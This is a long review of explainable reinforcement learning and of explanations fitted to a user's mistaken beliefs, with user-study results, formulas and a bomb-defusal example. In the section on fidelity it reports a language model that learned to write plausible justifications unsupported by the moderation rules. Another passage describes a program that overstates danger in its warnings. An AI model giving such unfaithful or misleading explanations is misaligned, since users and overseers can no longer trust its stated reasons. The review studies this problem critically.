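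Gajcin and colleagues compared a generative method with three versions of RACCER on a policy for moving bicycles between five stations in a simulated sharing scheme. Only 82% of the generative method's states were plausible. The rest broke basic constraints, such as the limit on how many bikes a station can hold. Its states also differed from the original in 69% of their features on average. RACCER's states were always plausible, but each took between 35 and 191 seconds to find. The generative method took less than a millisecond per state, after about 16 hours of training. RACCER also needs a simulator that it can restart from any state. The comparison did not involve users, so it did not measure which kind of counterfactual helps people more.

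### What does each option gain and lose?

Reward decomposition usually requires designers to split the reward into meaningful types, such as points and time, before training. The program then learns a separate action value for each type. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues proposed using these values to explain why a program prefers one action to another.

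Suppose the designers of the bomb game had deducted points for time directly. In this invented case, calling earns 30 points and loses 25 for time, while going alone earns 10 and loses none.

| | Points | Time | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calling | 30 | −25 | 5 |
| Going alone | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Advantage of going alone | −20 | +25 | +5 |

The totals, 5 and 10, show the rescuer only that going alone is better. The last row also shows her why. Going alone loses 20 points on the bomb but saves 25 in time, so time is the deciding reason.

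With more types of reward, a full list of differences gets long. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore introduced the "minimum sufficient explanation", the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. If going alone also avoided a risk to teammates worth 3 points, it would have advantages of 25 for time and 3 for risk, against a disadvantage of 20. The time advantage is enough to outweigh the disadvantage, so the adviser can leave out the risk.

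The separate values add up to the ordinary action value:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where *c* runs over the types of reward. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) proves this for the case where every component assumes the same policy π from then on. Without that condition, the points component might assume that she always calls later and the time component that she never does. The sum would then describe a future that no policy could deliver.

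Users normally see one bar for each type of reward under each action. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) points out that these bars don't show when the rewards will come. Users need that information in the real bomb game because it gives points only for bombs and has no separate penalty for time. In the earlier four-hour example, going alone is better only because of the later bombs, and a single bar for points would not show this. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits the value by both reward type and time.

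Bars look more exact than they are. If the time penalty were actually 20, the two actions would tie, and the display doesn't show the rescuer how close that is. The estimates can also be wrong. Anderson and colleagues' program appeared never to attack its friends unless it had no other option, yet its bars often showed large predicted penalties for harming them. The training method estimated the value of a policy that sometimes acted at random, and its estimates still included the penalties for those random attacks. Only eight of the 124 participants pointed out this "paranoia", and all eight had seen the bars.

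### What leads to what?

The bars show the rescuer that calling takes time, but not how time affects the number of points. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) use a graph to show the missing steps. They draw by hand which quantities in a game affect which others, and label each arrow with the action that causes the effect. While the policy trains, a program uses the recorded play to fit equations for the size of these effects.

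To answer "why this action?", the program follows the arrows from the action to the reward and reports the first and last links. To answer "why not that one?", it follows the chains for both actions and reports where they differ. In their example from the strategy game StarCraft II, a user asks why the policy is building a supply depot instead of barracks. The policy has one depot and, according to the equations, would choose barracks if it had three. The user therefore reads that more depots are desirable because the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings. The rescuer's version might be "Calling uses up three extra hours, and you need those hours for the other bombs".

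Madumal and colleagues tested the method on 120 people in four groups. After watching clips of the game with or without explanations, participants predicted the policy's next action in eight new clips. A correct answer earned two points and "I don't know" earned one, so answering "I don't know" every time would score 8 out of 16. The average score was 10.90 with causal explanations, 8.97 with explanations that only named relevant variables, and 8.53 with none. The gain from causal explanations over no explanation equals about one more correct prediction in eight. With a more detailed version of the graph, the average was 10.20, which was not significantly better than with no explanation.

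Because people drew the graph, it describes how they think the game works, and the policy may have learned to use something else. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) learns the arrows from recorded play instead. For each pair of variables, it estimates how much one affects later changes in the other, with the remaining variables held fixed. It keeps an arrow only if nearly all the estimates for that arrow fall on the same side of zero. Experts still choose the variables, and the estimates assume that no important one is missing.

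Eight experienced strategy-game players tried the learned graphs. They correctly predicted what would happen next in all eight cases with a graph, and in four of eight with SHAP values and access to earlier states. That is a demanding comparison, but Zhang and colleagues rightly call the evidence exploratory, given the small numbers.

### How does the policy behave in general?

Before relying on an adviser, a user may want to know how its policy behaves across many situations. A policy summary shows her a few selected moments of that behaviour. One method, HIGHLIGHTS, selects the states with the largest gap between the best and worst action values, the measure Torrey and Taylor used to ration advice. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines these moments with reward bars.

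This selection favours emergencies over routine play. It also relies on the policy's value estimates. If the network has never learned that a state is dangerous, the gap in that state may be small, and the summary will then leave out the situation the user most needs to see.

Another approach is to build a graph of the policy's behaviour by counting how often it moves from one kind of state to another. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, uses such graphs to explain driving by purpose, for example "the car stopped to avoid a collision". The method measures an intention as the probability that the car will reach the desired outcome. As Montese notes, this probability depends on both how strongly the policy pursues the outcome and how easy the outcome is to reach. For example, a policy that defuses every bomb when there is time to spare would score highly for intention to finish,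 even if it made no effort to hurry. Montese is developing a separate measure of what the car could achieve if it tried.

*BXRL* (2026) proposes explaining recurring patterns of behaviour, which lie between single actions and whole policies. It leaves open whether such explanations improve people's understanding or decisions.

### Fidelity

A common test of fidelity is whether the model behind an explanation can predict the policy's choices. CausalXRL's graphs predicted between 86% and 91% of actions across four tasks. On the simplest task, an ordinary decision tree did better, predicting 94%. The accuracy of Madumal and colleagues' graphs ranged from 57% for a walking robot to 95% for StarCraft II.

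A rule can predict a policy's choices without identifying the reasons for them. Suppose the hours and the bombs always run down together in the recorded games. A rule about the number of bombs left would then predict the policy's choices as well as a rule about the clock, even if the network used only the clock. To find out which feature the network uses, a designer can construct states with many bombs and little time, or change one feature and check whether the policy's choice changes. Zhang and colleagues present their graphs as stand-ins for the policy's behaviour and do not claim to recover what its network computes.

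An explanation that is completely faithful to the model can still be wrong about the world. The bars in Anderson and colleagues' study showed exactly what the networks predicted, but the predictions were wrong. This was useful for finding a bug, but an adviser that passed on the same numbers would give its users a bad reason for its advice.

Fluent text makes an explanation's low fidelity harder to notice. "Going alone is safer for your teammates" sounds sensible, but if the designers left danger out of both the policy's state and its reward, danger can't have affected its choice. Explanations written by the model that made the decision can have the same fault. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), a language model learned to write plausible, well-organised arguments for the correct label even when those arguments had no basis in the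 moderation rules.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) tests language models' explanations by changing one factor in the input, seeing whether the decision flips, and checking whether the explanation mentions that factor. It proposes rewarding the model for mentioning the factors that flip its decision and leaving out those that don't.

### Language models as explainers

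A language model can also explain a separate policy by running the methods above and describing their results. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for a policy that controls the water levels in four connected tanks. The user asks a question in ordinary language. One language model chooses a tool, such as SHAP, reward decomposition or a simulation of a different action, and another describes the resulting charts in text.

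On 90 test questions, the system chose the right kind of tool 97.5% of the time with GPT-4.1 and a few examples in the prompt, and 85.0% of the time with the smallest model and no examples. Newer models would probably do better.

Some questions, such as "Why don't we use an on-off controller instead?", require new code. The language model must write that controller before the system can simulate it, and it sometimes writes a different controller from the one the user meant. Kim and colleagues added one model to check the code and another to suggest repairs. Across seven runs of ten such requests, the repair step reduced both the number of attempts and the number of failures.

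None of these figures measures how often the text the user reads is wrong. Kim and colleagues judged the explanations by looking at examples and did not test them on users. The explaining model is also given a description of the tanks and told to relate the results to it, so it could write a good account of the physics that has little to do with the policy. An adviser could at least check every number and ranking in the text against the tool's output, though this would not catch an invented cause.

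### Do people understand the policy better?

Only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning included a user study, according to a survey cited in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025).

In one of the earlier comparisons, Anderson and colleagues gave saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither to 124 people without a background in AI. After watching 14 decisions, participants described how the program made its choices. Only the group with both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than the group with neither.

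But the extra information also hindered participants. They predicted each move before seeing it, and on three of the 14 decisions the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with neither predicted best. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. No group's predictions improved over the session.

Towers and colleagues tested whether people can tell what a policy is trying to achieve. They trained four programs to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. One hundred participants saw explanations of the programs' decisions and picked the goal from these four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

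| Explanation | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Video of the program in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Next action, in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Participants thought they understood the next-action description almost as well as the video, but they answered correctly about half as often. With saliency maps, they were confident or very confident in 47% of their answers, and only 24% of those answers were correct. They rated the expected rewards lowest, but their accuracy with them was the second highest. Most of that advantage came from one goal, because only the program whose goal was to lose a life had negative expected rewards.

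The task suits explanations that show the future, so it does not fairly test whether saliency maps help people see what mattered in a single choice. The survey also had no attention checks. The mismatch between ratings and accuracy is harder to dismiss, because it appears in other studies too. All 60 of Olson and colleagues' participants called their explanation useful, including the 30 whose success at finding the flawed program did not improve. By contrast, Madumal and colleagues' causal explanations improved predictions, but people who saw them did not rate their understanding or trust significantly higher than people who saw no explanation did.

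More recently, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) compared point counterfactuals, interval counterfactuals, feature importance and no explanation in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*. A point counterfactual names a single alternative, such as "with six hours left, you should call". An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as "with six to eight hours left". The 236 participants estimated house prices with help from a model that had not been trained by reinforcement learning.

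While the model's prediction was on screen, people who also saw interval counterfactuals came closer to the true house price than people who saw no explanation. This measures success at the task, though Röber and colleagues treat it as a sign of understanding the model. In a more direct test of understanding, participants predicted the model's output for new houses, and no type of explanation made a significant difference. Intervals also did not differ significantly from the other two types of explanation, although the paper describes them as clearly superior.

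In the final part of the experiment, participants chose whether to estimate each price themselves or let the model do it, and those who had seen interval counterfactuals chose the model more often than those who had seen no explanation. This may have been sensible, since people tended to make larger errors on their own. But Röber and colleagues did not vary the model's accuracy, so they can't tell whether the explanations would also have made people rely more on a worse model.

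## Fitting the explanation to the user's mistake

The methods in the previous section explain the policy, so two users in the same situation get the same explanation whatever they already know. For example, the rescuer with four hours left believes that her teammates need one extra hour, when they need three. Telling her "You only have four hours left" won't stop her from calling, even though the time left affects the policy's choice, because she can see the clock and has already allowed for it. To change her mind, the adviser has to correct her belief about how much extra time her teammates need.

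### The smallest correction that changes the choice

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) argues that a planner's explanation should take account of the person's model of the task as well as the planner's own. Each model covers the actions' effects and costs, the current state and the goal. Model reconciliation means correcting the person's model until the planner's choice makes sense in it. An explanation is complete if the planner's choice is the best one in the corrected model, and the shortest complete explanation is called "minimally complete".

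One example is a robot that has to tuck in its arm and crouch before moving, or it may topple. To a user who doesn't know this, the tucking looks like a wasted step. The explanation only needs to tell her that moving requires a tucked arm. She also doesn't know that it requires crouching, but the plan makes sense without that correction.

The bomb game works the same way. Suppose the rescuer wrongly believes that the trip takes one extra hour and that a bomb defused with help earns 35 points, when it actually earns 30. As before, all the bombs are the hardest type, and she plans to defuse the later ones alone.

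| What the adviser corrects | Value of calling | Value of going alone | Her choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 35 + 20 = 55 | 40 | Call |
| The points | 30 + 20 = 50 | 40 | Call |
| The travel time | 35 + 0 = 35 | 40 | Go alone |
| Both | 30 + 0 = 30 | 40 | Go alone |

Correcting the travel time is the minimally complete explanation. Correcting the points would tell her something true and new, but she would still make the wrong choice.

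A later correction can undo a minimal one. Suppose she instead believes that a joint defusal earns 22 points plus a nonexistent team bonus of 15. Once she knows the travel time, calling looks worth 37 and she goes alone. If she then finds out that a joint defusal earns 30, calling looks worth 45 and she goes back to calling. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation "monotonic" if no further correction can undo it. Here, a monotonic explanation would also have to tell her that there is no bonus.

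The program finds these explanations by searching through sets of corrections and solving the planning problem again for each set. Ten differences between the models give 1,024 possible sets. The smallest set may not be unique, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value some corrections more than other, theoretically equivalent ones.

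Chakraborti and colleagues also assume that the user's model is known, which skips the hard problem of inferring it, and that she plans as well as the planner does. But a player who never thinks past the bomb in front of her may have no false belief to correct. Because the model includes goals, the method also treats a difference in goals as an error. It could "correct" the sociable rescuer by telling her that only points count. Chakraborti and colleagues do allow the user to argue back and change the planner's model instead, but they don't develop this idea.

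### Finding the part of the reward that is missing

Reward coaching infers the gap in the user's knowledge from her actions. *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning* (Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes, 2019) assumes that people plan well but don't know about part of the reward. In the paper's example, one corner of a grid is worth 10 points and another is worth 100. A player who heads for the 10-point corner probably doesn't know about the 100-point one.

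The program divides the reward into parts and trains a policy for every combination of parts that the user might know. It compares her moves with each policy to estimate which parts she knows. It then simulates how the task would end if she carried on as she is and if she learned one more part, and selects the part that would improve the outcome most. Speaking is one of the robot's possible actions, so it speaks only when it expects speaking to be worth more than continuing the task. It tells her which of her actions will lead to failure, what that failure will be, and which part of the reward she has missed.

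Ten parts would require 1,024 policies, so the method suits only small tasks. It also can't represent a reward that the user imagines, such as the team bonus. The published formula seems to give the evidence too little weight, because it applies a softmax to probabilities. Suppose a run of moves has a probability of 0.01 under one hypothesis and 0.0001 under another. Bayes' rule gives odds of 100 to 1 for the first, whereas the softmax gives about 1.01 to 1.

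In the experiment, 26 people each filled a grid with coloured blocks alongside a robot arm. No colour could appear twice in the same row, and blocks of the same colour couldn't touch, even diagonally. Players had to put each block in a staging area and do a sum before placing it, which gave the robot time to object if the block would make the game unsolvable. One group heard only that the move would lead to failure, while the other also heard which rule the move would eventually break.

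Players failed eight of the ten games in which the robot gave warnings without reasons, compared with two of the ten in which it gave reasons. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time (Fisher's exact test), though the researchers had not planned the comparison. The remaining players made no errors and heard no warnings. Several players who got warnings alone wrote that they hadn't believed the robot. Of the two who failed despite getting reasons, one hadn't taken in what the robot said and the other had come to see it as a competitor.

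This result partly fills a gap in Li and colleagues' study, which had no group that got well-timed advice without a reason. Both groups here got their warnings at the same point, and the reason seems to have made a large difference. The players had already learned both rules and solved test puzzles on them, so they probably knew the rule but failed to see that the move would lead to breaking it. That is a planning error, which the method assumes people don't make, so the reason may not have worked by supplying a missing part of the reward. It may have just made the warning believable, in which case a more general reason might have worked too.

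### Putting the correction into words

An adviser that knows what to correct still has to say it in terms the user understands. Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes (2021), in *One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation*, use "policy elicitation" for the general task of getting someone to act differently by giving them information about the reward. Their example is a burning building. The person knows some of the exits but not where the fires are. The program simulates her likely route, marks the dangerous squares on it, and looks for phrases that cover those squares. It chooses the phrases by integer programming, a standard method for problems made up of yes-or-no choices:

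$$\min_x \sum_j c_j x_j + L \sum_k \sum_j v_{kj} x_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j u_{ij} x_j \ge 1 \text{ for every } i$$

Here x_j is 1 if the message uses phrase *j* and 0 otherwise, and c_j is the penalty for using that phrase, such as its length. The number u_ij is 1 if the phrase covers dangerous square *i*, and v_kj is 1 if it covers square *k* on the safe route. The constraint makes the message cover every dangerous square, and the large penalty *L* discourages phrases that would warn her off the safe route.

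Suppose two squares in the central hallway are on fire. "The north half of the building" covers both squares and the safe exit. "The central hallway" covers both squares but not the exit, so the program tells the user that the central hallway is on fire. This is false for part of the hallway, but it sends her the right way. Allowing such overstatement also makes the search faster. The program chose among nearly 10,000 phrases within 50 seconds, while an earlier method that required an exact description took one to two minutes with ten phrases.

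Chakraborti and colleagues, by contrast, allow only corrections that match the planner's own model. Overstating the danger in a hallway is harmless to someone who just needs to get out. But it would mislead someone going back for a colleague at the safe end, and that person might then doubt the next warning.

*Single-shot policy explanation to improve task performance via semantic reward coaching* (2025), by the same researchers, tested this kind of message on 38 people with five small tasks. One group read step-by-step instructions, and the other read which places or actions carried bad rewards. The two groups made about the same number of correct choices, 4.74 out of 5 with instructions and 4.31 with reward messages. The reward group trusted the adviser more and had accurate knowledge of the task in 4.11 cases, compared with 1.82 for the other group, partly because the reward messages stated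 the relevant facts. Everyone in a group apparently read the same messages, so the study doesn't test whether fitting them to the person helps.

### Choosing examples that the learner won't expect

Some mistakes, such as misjudging how a policy weighs one thing against another, are hard to correct in a sentence. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) uses examples instead. In its delivery task, a robot loses one point per step and three for going through mud. A learner first sees the robot take two extra steps to avoid mud. She can tell that mud is bad but not how bad, and may expect the robot to avoid it however long the detour. A good second example therefore shows the robot going straight through mud when avoiding it would take four extra steps. Together, the examples show that the penalty for mud is between the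 penalties for two and four steps.

To find such examples, the program keeps track of the reward weights a learner could still believe in. It samples from them, works out what a learner with each set of weights would expect the robot to do, and picks the example that rules out the most weights. The standard method instead compares the robot's route with routes that begin with one wrong step and are optimal afterwards. These can include a route that first avoids mud and later walks through it, which no learner would expect.

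Lee and colleagues tested both methods on 216 people, who watched the examples and then predicted the robot's route in new layouts. By the researchers' measure, both sets of examples eventually gave the same amount of information about the reward. On the hardest tests, people who saw examples chosen with the learner's expectations in mind got 44% right, compared with 37% for the standard method. On the easiest tests, they got 83% right, compared with 90%. The methods did not differ significantly overall, and the new one took more mental effort.

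The loss on easy tests came entirely from the version that presented all the features of the reward together, where people got 75% of those tests right. When the program introduced the features gradually, people got 91% right, as good as any group, though they reported the most effort. So the problem may have been the pace of the examples more than fitting them to expectations. The program also modelled a typical learner and did not adjust to individual answers. Lee and colleagues suggest adding that adjustment next.

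### Letting the user ask and answer back

A user's question reveals some of her beliefs. If she asks "Why not call? They're only an hour away", the adviser no longer has to infer her estimate of the travel time. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai et al., 2026) applies this idea to a robot arm on a wheelchair. If the user asks why the robot can't pick up the greenish cup, a language model checks whether the robot has information about such objects, whether the action is possible, whether the robot has detected that cup, and whether a precondition is blocking the action. The first mismatch it finds is used as the explanation.

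The user can also correct the robot. If the robot says that a microwave is closed and she replies that it is open, the robot overwrites its belief. This helps when the robot's cameras are wrong, but it replaces a true belief with a false one if she is mistaken.

Besch and colleagues tested their system on 40 recorded situations, three times each. It was right about missing objects every time, about blocked actions 79% of the time, and in its suggestions for recovery 78% of the time. Some errors came from odd names in the robot's database, where a kitchen cabinet appeared under its IKEA product name. A dictionary of such terms raised accuracy on blocked actions to 92%. The graders were one of the researchers and the language model that the system itself used, although their grades agreed closely. There was no user study, so the figures measure whether the explanations were correct, not whether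 they helped anyone.

### Suggesting changes that a person would make

Counterfactual explanations raise a further question of fit. A rejected loan applicant can learn that a higher income or a smaller loan would have changed the decision, but the nearest change on paper may be the hardest one for her to make. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, measure distance with a personal weight w_i for each feature:

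$$\text{distance}(x, x') = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{|x_i - x'_i|}{\text{range}_i}$$

With all weights equal to 1, this is ordinary proximity. In a pilot study, 20 people chose between two possible changes for each of 20 rejected applications. In 63.81% of cases, they preferred the change that was nearer by ordinary proximity. The other change was nearer under weights that the researchers had made up, which evidently didn't match what participants found difficult.

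In the main study, researchers interviewed 41 people twice. In the first interview, participants made 25 choices between pairs of changes, which the researchers used to estimate each person's weights. In the second, participants chose between the nearest change by ordinary proximity and one that was nearer by their own weights. They picked the personalised option 80.2% of the time. Many also had limits they would not cross. For example, one participant rejected any change that required a credit score above 780.

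Choudhury and colleagues then combined the limits and the weights in a model that first discards unacceptable changes and then picks the nearest remaining one. It correctly predicted 27 of 32 choices (84.37%, with a margin of error from roughly 68% to 93%), but on the same data that the researchers used to build it. This is weak evidence of an improvement on the 63.81%, partly because that figure comes from different people facing different choices. The 80.2% is better evidence because it comes from a direct comparison, using weights estimated in an earlier session.

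Ordinary proximity is still a weak baseline because it ignores difficulty. A fairer baseline would use the same participants' average weights. In the first session, one option in each pair was nearer according to a single ranking of the features taken from the pilot. Most participants chose that option only 40% to 60% of the time, which suggests that people differ in what they find difficult. The study measured only which changes people said they would prefer, so it doesn't show whether they would carry them out.

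### Training explanations on the decisions they lead to

All of these methods rely on a theory of what makes an explanation useful. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead train a language model to write whatever explanations lead people to decide correctly. Participants judged whether a short post was written by a person or by AI, and the explanations pointed out things to look for without giving a verdict.

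The researchers collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who saw explanations by ordinary language models and were right only 51.3% of the time. They used these decisions to train a simulator that predicts what a person will decide after reading a post and an explanation. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the language model for explanations that were likely, according to the simulator, to produce correct decisions. If *q* is the predicted probability of a correct decision, the reward was 1 + log *q*, with a floor of −5 and a small penalty for length.

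In the final experiment, Shu and colleagues randomly assigned 693 people to explanations from one of four training methods:

| What the training rewarded | Estimated accuracy of people's decisions |
| --- | --- |
| Correct decisions, predicted from real people's choices | 63.7% |
| Correct decisions, predicted from a language model's imitation of people | 55.1% |
| Explanations that a language model preferred | 51.0% |

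The fourth method, which rewarded the language model for its own correct answers, also did at least eight points worse than the first. Imitated decisions were a poor substitute for real ones because the language model was right 76.4% of the time when it imitated a participant, far more often than real people. Its decisions therefore couldn't show which explanations would mislead someone who lacked its knowledge.

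The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much even the best ones helped. People may also have inferred the model's verdict from its explanation. Shu and colleagues note that "look for informal emotive language" suggests a human writer, while pointing to neatly balanced phrases suggests AI. Training could have made these hints clearer without teaching people to recognise AI writing. A group that saw only the model's verdict would help separate these effects. The simulator also had no information about the individual reader, so the method fits explanations to people in general rather than to one person's mistake.

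### Does the personal fit itself help?

Adapting when an explanation appears can lower users' satisfaction. In *Less or More*, Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2025) had 44 people judge an assistant's recommendations on a simulated smartwatch. In one condition, a short structured explanation was always visible. In the adaptive condition, it appeared automatically only when the assistant's confidence was low, and otherwise users had to press a button to see it. Satisfaction with the recommendations was 0.43 points lower on a seven-point scale with the adaptive display than with the permanent one, though no lower than with no explanation. Thirty participants complained about the extra effort. But the display adapted to the assistant's confidence, not to the user, so the study is more a warning about hiding explanations than about fitting their content.

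Giving people the explanations they like is also risky. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) compared ways of choosing among three types of explanation. Participants followed inappropriate advice less often when the choice took account of both their preferences and their performance than when it took account of preferences alone. Using both also beat no personalisation, which makes the study one of the closest to a test of personal fit. But it personalised the type of explanation, not which of the user's beliefs to correct.

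None of these studies compares a reason chosen for one person's mistake with an equally good reason chosen for everyone. Lee and colleagues came close because their two sets of examples carried the same information, but they fitted the examples to a typical learner.

A general message can be hard to outperform. In *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, the cooking-game study by Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, tips drawn from records of workers' play significantly improved performance. If 70% of rescuers underestimate the travel time, a message about travel time corrects the right belief for 70% of them. An adviser that chooses a message for each user does better only if it identifies the right belief more than 70% of the time, assuming the messages are equally clear. Personalising the message should therefore help most when users make many different mistakes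 and the user model can distinguish those mistakes.

Li and colleagues' bomb game would be a good place to test this. Every group would get the same recommendation when the adviser predicts a mistake, but with different reasons. Participants in one group would each get a reason chosen for them, those in the second would get the reason that helps the most people, and those in the third would each get a reason chosen for another participant.

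## What interpretability costs and what it gains

An adviser can give simple reasons more easily if its expert policy is simple. Users can read a two-rule policy directly, so it needs no separate explanation, but it may earn less reward than a neural network. An adviser with a complex policy can also give simple advice. For example, the bomb adviser could keep its network and show the rescuer one short rule drawn from it.

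Readable policies and readable advice need different measurements. Making a policy readable is a disadvantage if it then earns less reward than an unreadable one when each acts alone. Readable advice is useful if it improves the user's own results, which are hard to predict from the policy's score. One rule from a good policy may help people more than the whole policy, if they can remember the rule and build on it.

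### Turning a neural policy into a tree

A decision tree expresses a policy as yes-or-no questions. In the bomb game, the only question could be whether the teammates need more than two extra hours, and the policy would be to go alone if they do. With four hours and four of the hardest bombs left, that is the right choice. With six hours left, calling would earn 10 more points than going alone. Adding a question about the time left would recover those points. Each added question can recover some reward, but it also makes the tree harder to read.

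The gradient methods that train neural networks don't work directly on such a tree, because a small change to a yes-or-no question usually has no effect and occasionally reverses a choice. In 2018, Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama got around this with VIPER, which first trains a network and then trains a tree to imitate it. Researchers call this kind of copying distillation. VIPER works in rounds:

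1. The network plays, and the program records each state and the network's choice.
2. The program fits a tree to these records.
3. The tree plays, and the program looks up what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches.
4. The program adds these choices to the records and fits a new tree.

The third step matters because one mistake can take the tree into states the network would never have visited, and records of the network's own play contain no examples of what to do there.

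VIPER also gives more weight to states where a wrong choice would be expensive. It measures this by the gap between the best and worst action values, which Torrey and Taylor used to ration advice. A formula from the same work shows why the weighting is needed. If J is a policy's expected total reward, then the reward that policy π loses compared with the optimal policy π* is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \big(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, \pi(s_t))\big)\right]$$

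Here V* and Q* are the values under optimal play, and the average is over the states that π itself visits. The share of choices on which a tree and a network agree is a poor measure of the reward the tree would lose. A tree could disagree with the network in a third of states and lose no reward if the options there are equally good, or it could lose the game by disagreeing in a single state.

VIPER's trees earned as much reward as the networks they copied on three small tasks, including a version of the video game Pong in which the program received the positions of the ball and paddles instead of pixels. If an adviser takes its recommendations from such a tree, the tree is the expert policy, so its questions explain each choice exactly. If the adviser keeps using the network and shows the tree only as an explanation, the explanation is wrong wherever the two recommend different actions.

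### A teammate that people can read and edit

In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) trained decision trees directly by reinforcement learning, without copying a network. During training, each question in a tree gives a graded answer so that gradient methods can adjust it, and the program converts the questions to strict yes-or-no ones. They started with trees of 256 leaves, the end points where the tree selects an action, then removed branches that no state could reach and questions that repeated earlier ones. The final trees had two and three leaves.

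The trees controlled a teammate in two cooking games based on Overcooked, where a person and a program make soup together. Paleja and colleagues compared them with neural networks, scoring each with the simulated partner it had trained with:

| Game | Tree | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The players have to cooperate | 315 | 403 |
| The players can cooperate or work alone | 171 | 295 |

The trees scored 22% and 42% less than the networks. These figures probably overstate how much readability lowers the score, because the networks also had a better training method, which used a varied population of partners instead of the single partner used for each tree.

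A simple program the researchers wrote by hand is further evidence that readability was not the main obstacle. In the second game, two players following its fixed rules for sharing ingredients scored 408, far more than the network. So a readable policy could beat the network, but training did not produce it.

Fifty people, in five groups of ten, then played four rounds of each game. One group played with the neural network, and the other four started with the tree. Of those four, one could not see the tree, one could see it, one saw a version that the program retrained after each round, and one could edit the tree themselves.

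Reading the tree had no measurable benefit when people who could see an unchanging tree were compared with people who could not see the same tree. With ten people per group, the study could have detected only a large benefit. In the second game, people who changed the tree scored significantly higher than people who had to accept it as it was, and not significantly lower than the neural network's group. In the game that forced cooperation, the network's group beat all four tree groups. Players who already knew about decision trees improved more in the second game. Ratings of the editing screen varied widely and averaged 58 out of 100.

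These programs were teammates that acted on their own, so the results apply only indirectly to an adviser. If the rescuer could edit the expert policy, she could add the collapsed stairwell that the designers left out. But she could also add her false belief about the travel time, and the adviser would then base its recommendations on it.

### Should the policy be readable at all?

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in 2019, arguing that designers should use them from the start in high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She reasoned that any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. She also argued that the trade-off between accuracy and readability is a myth when the data consist of meaningful features, such as a person's age and number of previous convictions.

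The hand-written cooking program fits her argument, but a good readable policy is useful only if someone can find it. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021) accept in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* that readable models often perform about as well as neural networks, and see finding them as the real challenge. Paleja and colleagues' trees were small partly because designers had given them ready-made facts, such as whether a pot was full, and had them choose among whole tasks, such as fetching an onion, instead of single steps. For tasks like chess, nobody has found a short list of rules that plays nearly as well as the best engines.

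Zachary Lipton pointed out in 2016 that a deep decision tree or a long list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a policy that people can read may not help them, as Paleja and colleagues' comparison suggests.

Rudin's argument seems stronger for people who inspect a policy than for those who receive its advice. An inspector has time to read a tree with a dozen leaves and notice that none of its tests concerns danger to the teammates, while the rescuer has a few seconds and reads one message. An adviser could therefore use a readable policy for inspection and still need a separate method for choosing what to tell the rescuer.

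### Choosing the one rule that helps most

*Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, the study by Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, approaches simplicity from the user's side. Its method distils the difference between what people do and what a trained policy would do into a single tip, leaving the policy itself unreadable. A tip ρ has the form "if condition ψ holds, take action *a*". The best tip is the one that would most improve people's own policy, π_H:

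$$\rho^* = \arg\max_{\rho} J(\pi_H \oplus \rho)$$

The symbol ⊕ means that people follow the tip where it applies and otherwise play as before. Nobody has records of how people play with a tip they haven't yet seen, so the researchers use an approximation based on *k* recorded games without tips:

$$\hat\rho = \arg\max_{\rho} \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{t=1}^{T} Q^*\big(s_{i,t},\,(a_{i,t}\oplus\rho)(s_{i,t})\big)$$

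For each candidate tip, the program goes through the recorded games, replaces the player's action with the tip's action wherever the tip's condition holds, and adds up the action values. It picks the tip with the highest total. A tip scores well if it corrects mistakes that are common and serious.

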